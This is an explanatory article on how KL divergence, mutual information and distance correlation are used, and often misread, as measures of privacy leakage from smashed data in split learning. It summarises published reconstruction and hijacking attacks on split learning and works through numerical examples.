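# Measuring privacy leakage from learned representations with KL divergence, distance correlation and structural similarity

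## What does it mean for a representation to leak its input?

Split learning trains one neural network across two computers. The data owner runs the first few layers on a local device, and a server runs the remaining layers, which usually make up most of the network. This lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on someone else's hardware without sending any scans. Instead, it sends activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The hospital's last layer is called the cut layer, and its activations are called smashed data.

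The device computes the smashed data from the scans, so the smashed data may still reveal information about the scans. Researchers commonly measure how much with Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, distance correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). None of these statistics was designed to measure privacy, and how to interpret them depends on what the server receives and what its operator can do with it.

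### One training step

Gupta and Raskar (2018), in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, described the method with two parties: Alice, who has the data, and Bob, who has the supercomputer. We call Alice's layers f and Bob's layers g. Both f and g start from random weights, and one step runs as follows.

1. The client (Alice) takes a batch of raw inputs x, for example 32 images, and computes the smashed data z = f(x).
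2. The client sends z to the server, together with the labels y, the correct answers for that batch.
3. The server computes the network's output g(z) and compares it with y. This gives the loss E, a number that grows as the output gets worse.
4. The server works backwards through g, computes how E would change with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts its weights to lower E. At the cut it stops and sends back ∂E/∂z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the smashed data.
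5. The client carries the calculation on from ∂E/∂z through f and adjusts its own weights.

Splitting the network doesn't change what it learns. Running f and then g is the same calculation as running the whole network, and the chain rule lets the client continue backpropagation from the gradient the server sends back. Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, trained a network to detect heart abnormalities in electrocardiograms (ECGs) and reached 98.9% accuracy with and without the split. But this also means that the client's layers are ordinary early layers, trained only for the task, and nothing in the procedure pushes them to hide information about the input.

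The "smashed" data can also be larger than the input. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, working on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The client's layers turn each image from 3,072 numbers into 64 grids of 8 by 8, or 4,096 numbers.

The client can avoid sending labels by keeping the last few layers of the model as well as the first, so that the server returns activations and the client computes the loss. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) recommends this U-shaped variant for hospitals, where a label may be a patient's disease status. Withholding labels matters even more for language models. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label for each word is the next word, so a client that sends its labels has sent its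 text. The server still receives smashed data and gradients in the U-shaped variant, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no change of layout removes this weakness.

### What the attacker does and knows

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do and already knows. The usual threat model for split learning is an honest-but-curious server (also called "semi-honest" or "passive"). The server carries out every step above correctly, but its operator studies the smashed data to learn about the inputs. An attempt to rebuild the input itself is called a reconstruction attack.

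Bob can reconstruct Alice's input without knowing her weights. Any function that turns z back into something close to x will do, and a neural network can learn one from examples. Gupta and Raskar thought such an attack was close to hopeless because they assumed Bob would need the weights. If Alice's part includes a fully connected layer (one in which every output depends on every input) with N outputs, those outputs can be in any of N! orders without affecting the network. With 4,096 outputs and one second per guess, trying every order would take longer than the age of the universe.

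Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, showed how an honest server can rebuild a client's images from their representations. Using public images similar to the client's, the server trains a stand-in for the client's network f, guided by its own network g, and a decoder that turns the stand-in's output back into images. On its own, this fails on the client's images because the stand-in learns a different representation from f. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the stand-in's output from the client's real smashed data, and trained the stand-in until the two were hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with the network split at its seventh level, the attack rebuilt the client's images with a mean squared error below 0.025. Earlier passive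 attacks had produced nothing useful in that setting.

The term "honest-but-curious" describes only the server's behaviour, so two results that use it may concern very different attackers. In *NoPeek* (2020), a defence against reconstruction, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues assumed an attacker who has some raw images and the matching smashed data, and can therefore train a decoder directly on the pairs.

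A malicious server, which is a stronger assumption, can exploit step 5, in which the client adjusts its weights to whatever gradient arrives. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) introduced the feature-space hijacking attack, in which the server drops the classification task. The server trains a small pilot network on public images, along with an inverse that turns the pilot's output back into images. It then uses a discriminator, which compares the pilot's output with the client's, to forge a gradient that makes the output of f more like the pilot's. After one to three thousand steps, depending on the images, the two outputs overlap, and the inverse can decode the client's data too. The final error hardly changed across the four cut depths tested. The U shape gives no protection, since the server can ignore the gradient that the client sends back.

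A client may be able to detect forged gradients by including mislabelled samples and checking whether the gradients respond as they should. Liu and colleagues describe a way around this check, SplitSpy, which identifies the likely test samples by their high error and returns honest gradients only for those. This forgery is also possible only during training. Khan and Michalas (2025) note in *Oops!... They Stole it Again* that a trained model needs no gradients when it is in use, though the client still sends smashed data.

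A malicious server that hijacks training produces a different f than an honest run does. Scores computed on smashed data from the honest run therefore do not measure leakage from the hijacked run, whichever statistic is used.

### Why early activations still look like the picture

A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say 3 by 3 weights, across an image and at each position outputs a weighted sum of the pixels underneath. The outputs of each filter form a grid called a channel or feature map. Since each output depends on a small patch, and neighbouring outputs come from neighbouring patches, the channel keeps the layout of the image. A filter may blur the image or pick out its edges, but the outline of a cat stays roughly where it was. When plotted in shades of grey, a channel often looks like a faded copy of the input. Researchers call this visual invertibility.

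In *Binarizing Split Learning for Data Privacy Enhancement and Computation Reduction* (2022), Pham, Abuadbba and colleagues plotted such channels from the first convolutional layer of several networks. Part of the shape remained even after they forced every activation to +1 or −1. Abuadbba and colleagues found the same with one-dimensional heartbeat signals, where some channels traced nearly the same curve as the original after two convolutional layers.

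The resemblance fades with depth because each further layer draws on a wider patch of the image, subsampling discards values, and a fully connected layer mixes all positions together. By the data-processing inequality, nothing the network computes from z alone can carry more information about x than z does, but no information has to be lost. If the client shuffled the pixels of every image in the same secret order, nobody would recognise the picture, yet an attacker with enough matched pairs of original and shuffled images could learn the order and undo it perfectly. A visible likeness is therefore good evidence of leakage, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of safety. Zhu and colleagues found that reconstruction gets harder as the cut moves deeper and easier as the client's layers get wider, because wide layers send more numbers.

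### Two places to take a score

For the data owner, leakage is what someone who sees the smashed data can learn about the raw input. It has been hard to define more precisely. In *NoPeek*, Vepakomma and colleagues describe leakage as the risk that someone can invert the activations, and measure it by the distance correlation between the input and the activations. If leakage is defined as that score, a defence that lowers distance correlation has reduced leakage regardless of what an attacker can still do.

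Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, start from the attacker instead. They define leakage as −H(X̂|X), where X̂ is the attacker's guess at the input X, and the entropy H grows with how widely the guesses scatter for a given input. For inputs of d numbers, this puts a floor under the attacker's average error:

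E‖X − X̂‖² / d ≥ e^(2H(X̂|X)/d) / (2πe)

Widely scattered guesses must have a large error, but tightly clustered guesses can also have one if they cluster around the wrong picture. An attacker who always guesses the same grey square has no scatter, so measuring leakage by scatter alone would count this as extreme leakage. Deng and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only unbiased attackers, whose guesses average out to the true input. Decoders that learn from public images generally do not meet that condition, because their guesses are biased towards the images they were trained on.

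In practice, evaluators compute one of the simpler scores in one of two places. Direct comparison scores the smashed data against the raw input, with no attack in between. The two may differ in shape, so they often need some preparation first. Abuadbba and colleagues averaged neighbouring values of each ECG until it was as short as a channel, then scored the 16 channels separately over 10,000 signals. Pham and colleagues scored the channels against the image and reported the mean. Direct comparison takes little compute and doesn't depend on an attacker's skill, and the client can add the score to the training objective as a leak loss, so that training reduces it. But the evaluator must assume that the similarity between z and x tracks how well someone could recover x from z. That assumption fails for the shuffled picture, whose SSIM against the original would be close to zero even though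 an attacker could recover all of it.

Comparison after attack runs a reconstruction attack on the representation and scores the result against the raw input. The reconstruction and the input have the same shape, and the score relates to the harm the data owner fears. This method assumes that the evaluator's attack is about as good as a real attacker's. A poor reconstruction may mean that the data is safe or that the attack is weak, so Deng and colleagues describe scores of this type as lower bounds on leakage. For example, the seventh-level cut on CIFAR-10 would have looked safe to anyone who tested it with the earlier passive attacks.

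*FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured leakage both in what clients upload and in what an attacker reconstructs from it. Clients upload shrunken images instead of activations, and the attacker searches for an input whose encoded version matches the upload. Among other measures, the paper used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which expresses pixel error in decibels (higher means closer to the original). The lowest scores across four image sets were 6.74 dB for the uploaded images and 6.87 dB for the attacker's reconstructions. Reconstructions from split federated learning, a variant of split learning that also averages the clients' layers, reached 32 to 39 dB. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical error is about 0.45 at FedPix's lowest scores and 0.025 or less for split federated learning.

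Both comparisons need the raw input, so a real attacker cannot compute either. In the first attempt by Zhu and colleagues, the decoder's error was low on the public images and high on the client's, but only the researchers, who held both sets, could see the difference. A client can score its own smashed data, and in published experiments one team usually acts as client, server and attacker.

### Which way the scores point

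KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are equal, and its value generally changes if they are swapped. Distance correlation measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly paired variables depend on each other, by checking whether inputs that are far apart also have smashed data that are far apart. SSIM measures how alike two aligned images are in local brightness, contrast and pattern, with 1 for identical images.

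Researchers interpret higher distance correlation and SSIM as more leakage, and higher KL divergence as less. By this interpretation, a defence that "raises KL and lowers SSIM" has improved on both measures.

### What the defender wants to hide

The most obvious thing to hide is the whole input, such as every pixel of a scan or every word of a letter. Reconstruction attacks try to recover it, and most leakage scores are meant to measure how much of it is exposed.

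A defender may care more about one attribute than about the whole image. Pasquini and colleagues adapted their hijacking attack by replacing the inverse network with a one-layer classifier, which they trained on public face photographs with gender labels. It inferred the gender of the people in the client's photographs with over 90% accuracy, and in fewer steps than a full reconstruction took. They coded gender as a single yes-or-no value, which an attacker can get right while getting nearly every pixel wrong, so a score over the whole image may barely reflect this leak. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) proposes a measure with a proven link to reconstruction error. The paper says the measure probably also works for property inference (attacks that infer attributes), but that this is unclear.

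Reconstructions with the same pixel error can differ in how recognisable their content is. Pham and colleagues ran the hijacking attack on handwritten digits, against ordinary split learning and against their own version with two-valued activations. With the cut after the first convolutional layer, the mean squared error of the reconstructions was 0.7 in both cases. A digit classifier correctly identified 71% of the reconstructions from ordinary split learning and 10% of those from the two-valued version, which is chance level. FedPix, by Zhao and colleagues, is designed to limit what an attacker can visually recover, though they do not claim that it stops every attack. A defence can succeed at this and still reveal an attribute, as when a face is too blurred to identify but clear enough to show a beard.

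## What does KL divergence tell you about leakage?

Papers on privacy in split networks use the name "KL divergence" for at least three different calculations. Some papers compare how often each brightness value occurs in an image and in a feature map. Others run a classifier on both and compare its outputs. Others compare real pairs of input and activation with randomly mixed pairs, which gives the mutual information between the two. Researchers read a high value as a sign of safety in the first two calculations and as a sign of leakage in the third. A claim that a defence "raises KL divergence", or that KL divergence is linked to distance covariance, therefore means little unless the reader knows which calculation was used.

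### The definition

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, P and Q, over the same set of outcomes. For discrete distributions, Hazewinkel, in *Kullback-Leibler information*, gives the formula as

D(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i under P and Q. With the natural logarithm the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Each term asks how many times likelier an outcome is under P than under Q, and the sum weights the answers by P. The total is never negative, equals zero only when P and Q are the same, and has no upper limit.

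Because the weights come from P, swapping the two distributions usually changes the result. If half of an image's pixels are black and half are white, while a feature map is 99% black and 1% white, the divergence is 1.61 nats with the image as P and 0.64 nats with the feature map as P. Readers therefore need to know the direction to interpret a reported KL score.

Empty bins cause a bigger problem. If the feature map is entirely black, the white bin has a probability of 0.5 in the image and 0 in the map, so D(image‖map) is infinite. D(map‖image) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the empty bin contributes nothing. Programmers usually avoid the infinity by adding a tiny constant to every bin, but then the score depends on the constant. In this example, a constant of one in a million gives 6.2 nats and a constant of one in ten billion gives 10.8.

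### Comparing histograms

The simplest way to apply the formula to images is to sort the pixel values into bins from dark to light, do the same with the values in a feature map, and compare the two histograms. The evaluator must first put both on one scale, since pixels usually run from 0 to 255 and activations can take any range. A low score means the feature map has about the same mix of dark and light as the image, and researchers interpret a low score as leakage.

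Take an image whose pixels fall into four bins, from darkest to lightest, in the proportions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Its photographic negative has the proportions (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7). The two middle terms vanish, which leaves

0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) = 0.6 ln 7 ≈ 1.17 nats

Anyone can recover the original image by inverting the negative, yet the negative scores as noticeably different from the original. Randomly shuffling the original's pixels leaves the number in each histogram bin unchanged, so the shuffled image scores exactly 0, the same as a perfect copy.

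The histogram score does not depend on where each value sits in the image, although that arrangement carries most of the image's content. It also does not depend on which input produced which output. If a client swapped the feature maps of two patients whose scans had the same histogram, neither map's score would change. A client that sent a stock photograph with a matching histogram, without using the scans at all, would score 0, which would look like total leakage.

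It is unclear whether Pham and colleagues used this calculation in their work on two-valued activations, because they do not state how they turned an image or a channel into a probability distribution, which of the two was P, or how they handled empty bins.

Another possibility, besides histograms, is to divide each pixel's value by the sum of all of them, so that the image becomes a distribution over positions. Shuffling the pixels does change this version of the score. For example, a two-pixel image with brightness shares of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8 ln 9, or 1.76 nats, against its mirror image. But a reversible rearrangement would then count as protection. If Pham and colleagues did use histograms, with the image as P, a two-valued channel would fill at most two bins, and the constant added to the empty bins would largely determine the score. This may be part of why two-valued activations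 scored higher than ordinary ones.

Pham and colleagues credit the metric to *Dropping Activation Outputs with Localized First-layer Deep Network* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2017), which also gives no formula. Dong and colleagues ran an attack and compared the input with its reconstruction, not with the activations. Their network classified handwritten digits, and its first layer ran on the user's device. The attacker knew that layer's weights and multiplied the activations by them to recover an approximate picture of the input.

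When the attacker worked from the first layer, the outline of the digits was still recognisable, and the KL scores for a 1, a 2 and a 6 were 2.32, 1.49 and 1.51. From the second layer, nobody could make out the outline, and the scores were 2.63, 1.58 and 1.56. Losing the outline therefore raised the scores by only 0.05 to 0.31, while the scores for the 1 and the 2 differed by 0.83 at the first layer alone. A reader could not tell from a score of 1.58 alone whether the digit was recognisable.

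In another experiment, they switched the activation function to the sigmoid and set 4 of the first layer's 800 outputs to zero. They judged the reconstructions too distorted to be useful and concluded that the method encrypts the data. The KL divergence scores were 2.03, 1.34 and 1.35, lower than for the recognisable digits above. A lower score is usually taken to mean more leakage, so these scores imply that the distorted reconstructions leaked more than the recognisable ones.

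### Comparing a classifier's outputs

*YerbaBuena* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used KL divergence to decide how many layers of an image classifier to hide from a cloud operator. The hidden layers ran in an enclave, a protected region of the processor whose memory the operator can't read. The remaining layers ran outside it, so the operator could see the activations that left the enclave, much as a server does in split learning.

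They reasoned that if a feature map still shows what the photograph shows, a good classifier will assign both to similar categories. They turned every feature map into an image and passed it to a separate classifier, together with the original photograph. Writing C(x) for the list of class probabilities that this classifier produces for a picture x, the score of a layer is

min over feature maps j of D( C(x) ‖ C(map j) )

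The minimum is the score of the most revealing map, so it is a more cautious measure than the average that Pham and colleagues reported. If one of 64 channels were a perfect copy with a score of 0 and the others scored 3, the average would still be 2.95.

As a baseline, Gu and colleagues used the divergence between C(x) and a uniform distribution, which represents an attacker who considers every class equally likely. They allowed a cut at a layer only if that layer and all later ones scored above the baseline. The baseline was 3.00, and under this rule they enclosed the first 4 layers of a 17-layer network, the first 3 of a 28-layer network and the first 21 of a 306-layer network.

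The 306-layer network shows why later layers need checking too. Its score at layer 4 was 5.24, which would have made a cut there look safe. At layer 5 the score fell to 2.27, too low for a cut to look safe, because that layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers directly.

The baseline on its own is a weak test of safety. In the 17-layer network, the first layer's maps look the most like the photograph, yet they all scored above the baseline of 3.00, from 3.08 to 9.27. A score of 9.27 means that the classifier gave very little probability to the classes it had found in the photograph, which can happen because the map looks unlike anything in its training data. The map may still be useful to an attacker. A picture with its pixels shuffled in a secret order would probably score high for the same reason.

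The baseline also depends on the classifier's confidence. For N classes it equals ln N minus the entropy of C(x), so with 1,000 classes it is 6.9 nats if the classifier is certain and much lower if the classifier spreads its probability widely. An ambiguous photograph therefore has a lower baseline, which the divergences of its feature maps exceed more easily.

A larger gap is that class probabilities capture only part of what is private in a photograph. Gu and colleagues motivate their work with a picture taken from a driver's seat, where a touchscreen map shows the location and the dashboard shows the speed. The classifier's top five classes for it were all types of vehicle (racer, beach wagon, limousine, sports car and cab). Another driver's photograph could get almost the same probabilities, and so a KL divergence near 0, without revealing where the first driver was.

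Gu and colleagues meant the score to cover only what a person can see in the feature maps. They relied on the enclave to stop reconstruction attacks, because it hides the weights of the first layers and blocks unauthorised queries. Zhu and colleagues later rebuilt images in split learning without the client's weights, so this protection may be weaker than it seemed in 2018.

*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018) applied the same kind of score after each of twelve training epochs (full passes through the training data). The lowest scores were close to zero for the first three layers and rose to the uniform baseline or above after layer 4. The paper concludes that enclosing four layers guarantees the best confidentiality for that network. The score can support a claim that, to a classifier, the later maps no longer look like the input, but it cannot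 guarantee confidentiality against an attacker who trains a decoder.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is also a KL divergence, but between distributions over pairs. The joint distribution gives the probability of each input occurring together with each activation. The product of the marginals gives the probability that the same pair would have if inputs and activations were unrelated. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, write the relationship as

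I(X; Z) = D( P(X,Z) ‖ P(X)P(Z) )

Suppose a hospital has four scans and sends each equally often. If every scan has its own activations, each of the four pairs of scan and activations that occur has a probability of 1/4, compared with 1/16 if scans and activations were unrelated. The mutual information is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and an observer who knows which activations belong to which scan can always identify the scan. If two scans share one set of activations and the other two share another, the mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and the observer can only narrow the choice to two scans. If all four scans produce the same activations, the mutual information is 0.

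A high value therefore means that the activations narrow down the input a great deal, which is leakage. Unlike the histogram score, mutual information depends entirely on which input goes with which output. It also stays the same under any continuous transformation that someone could undo, as Belghazi and colleagues point out. The four-bin image gives quite different answers under the two calculations:

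| What the client sends | Histogram KL divergence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 0 | maximum |
| The photographic negative | 1.17 | maximum |
| The pixels in a fixed secret order | 0 | maximum |
| The same stock photograph every time, with a matching histogram | 0 | 0 |
| A blank image | infinite | 0 |

This makes mutual information a much better match for the idea of leakage, but it also has gaps. It doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. If the client scrambled every image with a fixed secret key, mutual information would stay at its maximum, although an attacker with neither the key nor any matched pairs might recover nothing. It also weights all information equally, so a yes-or-no attribute such as a diagnosis contributes at most 0.69 nats, however sensitive it is.

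For ordinary client layers, mutual information may not even distinguish one network from another. These layers add no noise, so the input determines the activations exactly. When inputs and activations vary continuously, the joint distribution is concentrated on a set that has zero probability under the product of the marginals. As in the empty-bin problem, this makes the mutual information infinite. Stored images have finitely many possible values, so their true mutual information is finite, but it equals the full entropy of the input whenever no two inputs produce the same activations. Two networks could both reach this maximum even if images were easy to rebuild from one network's activations and hard to rebuild from the other's.

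### Estimating it with a neural network

Nobody can list the probability of every possible scan, so evaluators estimate mutual information from samples. Belghazi and colleagues do this with a method called MINE, which trains a network T that takes an input and an activation and outputs one number.

1. Take a batch of inputs x, each with its own activations z.
2. Shuffle the activations within the batch, so that each input now has activations z̄ that generally belong to another input.
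3. Run T on the real pairs and on the mixed pairs.
4. Calculate V = mean of T(x, z) − ln( mean of exp T(x, z̄) ).
5. Adjust the weights of T to raise V, and repeat with new batches. The final V is the estimate.

The method relies on Donsker and Varadhan's result that V, computed with exact averages, never exceeds the true KL divergence for any T. V equals the true KL divergence when T is the logarithm of the ratio between a pair's probability in the joint distribution and its probability in the product of the marginals. In the hospital example with four distinct activations, the best T outputs ln 4 for a real pair and a very large negative number for a wrong one. The first average is then ln 4. In the second, a quarter of the randomly mixed pairs are correct by chance and contribute 4 each, so the average is 1 and its logarithm is 0. V is therefore ln 4, which is the true KL divergence. A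 network that has learned nothing and outputs a constant gives V = 0.

If T is undertrained, the leakage estimate is therefore too low, and an evaluator could mistake this for privacy, just as with a weak reconstruction attack. Belghazi and colleagues tested the method on bell-curve distributions, where they could calculate the true value. The estimates were virtually indistinguishable from the true values for pairs of single numbers, and clearly better than those of an older nearest-neighbour method for variables with twenty dimensions. Smashed data often has far more dimensions than these test variables, sometimes thousands.

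The theoretical support is also weaker than the original paper suggested. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) identified an error in the original paper's sample-size guarantee and proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound from a modest number of samples without further assumptions. *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025) still reported that the theory could not show whether the algorithms used in practice find good approximations.

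### Smart meters

*Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Split Learning Framework for Smart Grid Load Forecasting* (Iqbal, Gope and Sikdar, 2024) uses MINE to measure leakage from household electricity data. Hourly consumption can show when someone is at home and which appliances they own. In its system, each smart meter runs the first part of a forecasting network on its own data and sends the activations to a local grid station, which forwards them to the electricity provider for the rest of the calculation.

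They used a small network for T, with three layers of 100, 50 and 1 neurons, and trained it for 10,000 epochs. The input was 96 hours of data from one randomly chosen household, with one number per hour for the load and four that encode the date and time. The activations had 512 numbers per hour. The estimated mutual information was 9.12 between the input and itself, 3.32 between the input and its activations, 2.6 after they added random noise to the activations, and 1.83 between the input and pure noise.

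Iqbal and colleagues concluded that leakage was minimal, because 3.32 is much closer to the 1.83 estimated for noise than to the 9.12 estimated when the activations were a perfect copy of the input. The comparison with noise is a useful check, but the true mutual information between an input and independent noise is 0, so the 1.83 is entirely estimator error and 3.32 can't be a literal number of nats. The 9.12 is how much this estimator could detect from a perfect copy, which may be far less than the input contains, so it isn't a true upper limit either.

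They attributed the low value for the activations to the complex, non-linear relationship that the first part of the network creates. But non-linearity alone cannot lower mutual information. Belghazi and colleagues showed this by applying a linear function, a cube and a sine to the same variable before adding noise, and their estimate depended only on the noise. The forecasting network does discard some frequency components, so it may lose some information. But it also turns 5 numbers per hour into 512, so the value may instead be low because T was too small to capture the information in so many numbers.

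The input also includes date and time codes, so some of the estimated 3.32 may reflect the calendar rather than the household's consumption. Iqbal and colleagues assume that the grid station and the provider may collude and that they have the whole network, including the layers that run on the meters. An attacker with this access could test guesses about a household's data by running them through those layers, but the paper reports no reconstruction attack to compare with the estimate.

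Iqbal and colleagues suggest that a client could estimate the mutual information of each batch and withhold any batch that seems too revealing. Training an estimator each time would be demanding for a smart meter, which their design otherwise limits to light computation.

They also used the score to test differential privacy, a method that adds enough random noise that changing one record can alter the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε requires more noise. At ε = 0.5 the estimated mutual information fell to 1.86, about the level of pure noise, and the forecasts' mean absolute error rose by 36%. At ε = 2.5 the error rose by 16%. Above ε = 5 the forecasts were about as accurate as without noise, but the estimated mutual information was also back to its level without noise, about 3.3.

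## What does distance correlation tell you about leakage?

Distance correlation measures whether inputs that are far apart also have smashed data that are far apart. It has a fixed formula, so an evaluator doesn't need to train a network to estimate it, as they would to estimate mutual information with MINE. *NoPeek* (Vepakomma et al.) gives this as a reason for using distance correlation as a loss term to reduce leakage.

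A high distance correlation over a large batch shows that the smashed data depend on the input, but a low score is much weaker evidence of privacy, because an attacker can sometimes recover the input exactly when the score is only about 0.1. Vepakomma, Gupta and colleagues (2019) argued in *Reducing leakage in distributed deep learning for sensitive health data* that lowering distance covariance, the unnormalised version of the score, also lowers a product of KL divergences, but their argument doesn't hold.

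### The calculation

Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced distance correlation in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007). Calculating it for n inputs x₁ to xₙ and their smashed data z₁ to zₙ takes four steps.

1. Compute the distance between every two inputs, aₖₗ = |xₖ − xₗ|, and between the smashed data of every two inputs, bₖₗ = |zₖ − zₗ|. These are Euclidean distances: square the differences between matching numbers, add them up and take the square root. This gives two tables with n rows and n columns.
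2. Double-centre both tables. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results Aₖₗ and Bₖₗ.
3. Multiply matching entries and average the products. This gives the squared distance covariance, V²(x, z) = (1/n²) Σ AₖₗBₖₗ.
4. Normalise, using the distance covariance of x with itself and of z with itself:

R² = V²(x, z) / √( V²(x, x) · V²(z, z) )

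The distance correlation R is the square root of this ratio. If all the inputs or all the smashed data are identical, the denominator is zero, and Székely and colleagues set R to 0.

Without the centring, one input far from all the others would dominate its distance table. After centring, an entry is positive when two items are further apart than expected from their average distances to the rest.

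The inputs and the smashed data can have different numbers of dimensions, because the calculation compares only the two n-by-n tables. This suits split learning, where an image and its smashed data often differ in size.

For a small example, take three inputs with the values x = (0, 1, 2), and let the client send the distance of each from 1, so that z = (1, 0, 1). The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is 0, because z falls and then rises by the same amount. The distances are:

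| Pair of samples | Distance in x | Centred (A) | Distance in z | Centred (B) | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | −4/9 | 0 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

Pairs of different samples appear twice in the full tables, so the products add up to 72/81. Dividing by n² = 9 gives V²(x, z) = 8/81. The same calculation gives V²(x, x) = 40/81 and V²(z, z) = 16/81. Therefore R² = 8/√640 ≈ 0.32 and R ≈ 0.56.

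Papers differ on which of these two numbers they call the distance correlation. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) uses the name for R, as Székely and colleagues do, while *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses it for an estimate of R². The difference matters most for low scores, which defenders report as successes. A score of 0.2 means R is 0.2 under the first convention and about 0.45 under the second.

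### What the extreme values mean

Over the whole population of possible inputs, R is 0 only if x and z are independent, in which case the smashed data contain no information about the input. Ordinary correlation lacks this property, as the three-point example shows. In a small sample, R is usually above 0 even when x and z are independent.

A client computes its smashed data from the input, so the two are dependent unless the client sends a constant or pure noise. A test for exact independence is therefore of little use. Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, developed a test of whether the distance correlation exceeds a chosen threshold. Their test suits leakage better, but the evaluator still has to justify the threshold, and R alone doesn't determine how well an attacker can reconstruct x.

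At the other extreme, a sample has R = 1 only if the smashed data are a copy of the inputs after shifting, rotating or reflecting them all together, or rescaling them all by one common factor. These operations don't change the relative distances between samples, so they leave R unchanged in general. A photographic negative is a reflection plus a shift, and reordering every image's pixels in the same secret way is a rotation or reflection in the space of all pixels. Distance correlation correctly gives both a score of 1, whereas the histogram version of KL divergence scored the negative as different from the original. Distance correlation also correctly gives a score of 0 to a client that always sends the same stock photograph.

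Vepakomma and colleagues considered this invariance well suited to a loss that penalizes leakage in computer vision. If R is the loss, training can't lower it merely by reordering the activations or scaling them all down.

### What a value in between means

Distance correlation is high when inputs that lie close together have smashed data that lie close together. A server operator who holds a few leaked scans and their smashed data could exploit this. When smashed data from a new scan arrive, the operator can find the leaked scan whose smashed data are most similar and guess that the new scan resembles it. This works well only if similar smashed data come from similar scans.

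But an attacker with a trained decoder doesn't need similar inputs to have similar representations. Suppose each input is a single pixel with 256 equally common brightness levels, and the client swaps each level for another using a fixed, random, one-to-one table. Anyone who has the table, or enough matched pairs to work it out, can recover every pixel exactly. The mutual information is at its maximum of 5.5 nats, yet the distance correlation R is typically about 0.1 because neighbouring levels usually land far apart.

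A network could also lower the score without discarding any information. If the client's layers multiplied one activation by a very large number, that activation would determine nearly all the distances between smashed data. R would then be close to the distance correlation between the input and that single activation, although the server would still receive the other activations.

Distance correlation is also symmetric, but leakage concerns only how well someone can infer x from z. In the three-point example, x determines z, but z = 1 leaves two candidates for x. R is 0.56 in both directions. *Differential Distance Correlation and Its Applications* (2025) describes a directional alternative by Chatterjee, which equals 1 only when a specified variable is a function of the other.

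Intermediate values of distance correlation (R) are hard to compare. For two variables that jointly follow a bell curve, Székely and colleagues derived an exact formula, which gives R ≈ 0.45 when the ordinary correlation is 0.5. In that case, the best prediction of one variable from the other removes a quarter of its variance. *An Interpretable Measure for Quantifying Predictive Dependence between Continuous Random Variables* (2025) gives an example in which two variables have a strong functional relationship but R² is about 0.2, so R is again about 0.45.

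Finally, R gives every pixel equal weight. For scans of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the distance between two scans is 10 if one is brighter by 0.1 everywhere, and 5 if they differ only by a lesion that changes 100 pixels by 0.5. In a collection of scans that differ mainly in exposure, a client that sent only the average brightness could therefore get a high score without revealing any lesions. A client that sent only whether there was a lesion would get a much lower score, even though it had disclosed the diagnosis.

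### Distances between samples or within one signal

An evaluator has to decide what counts as a sample, and there are two common choices. In *NoPeek*, each sample is a whole image, so a batch of 32 images gives 32-by-32 distance tables and one score. The other choice is to treat the points inside a single signal as the samples, which gives each recording its own score. For a heartbeat recording, aₖₗ is then the difference in voltage between moments k and l, and bₖₗ is the difference in a channel's activation between the same moments.

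Abuadbba and colleagues shortened each ECG before scoring it, saying that distance correlation needs two vectors of the same length. This is true only when the distances are between points within a signal, because each time point in the recording must be paired with one in the channel. When the distances are between samples, the lengths don't matter.

The two layouts can give opposite answers:

| What the client sends | Distances between samples | Distances within one signal |
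|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of each heartbeat | 1 | 1 |
| Each heartbeat upside down | 1 | 1 |
| Each heartbeat with its moments in the same secret order | 1 | Much lower |
| The same average heartbeat for every patient | 0 | High, if patients' heartbeats look alike |

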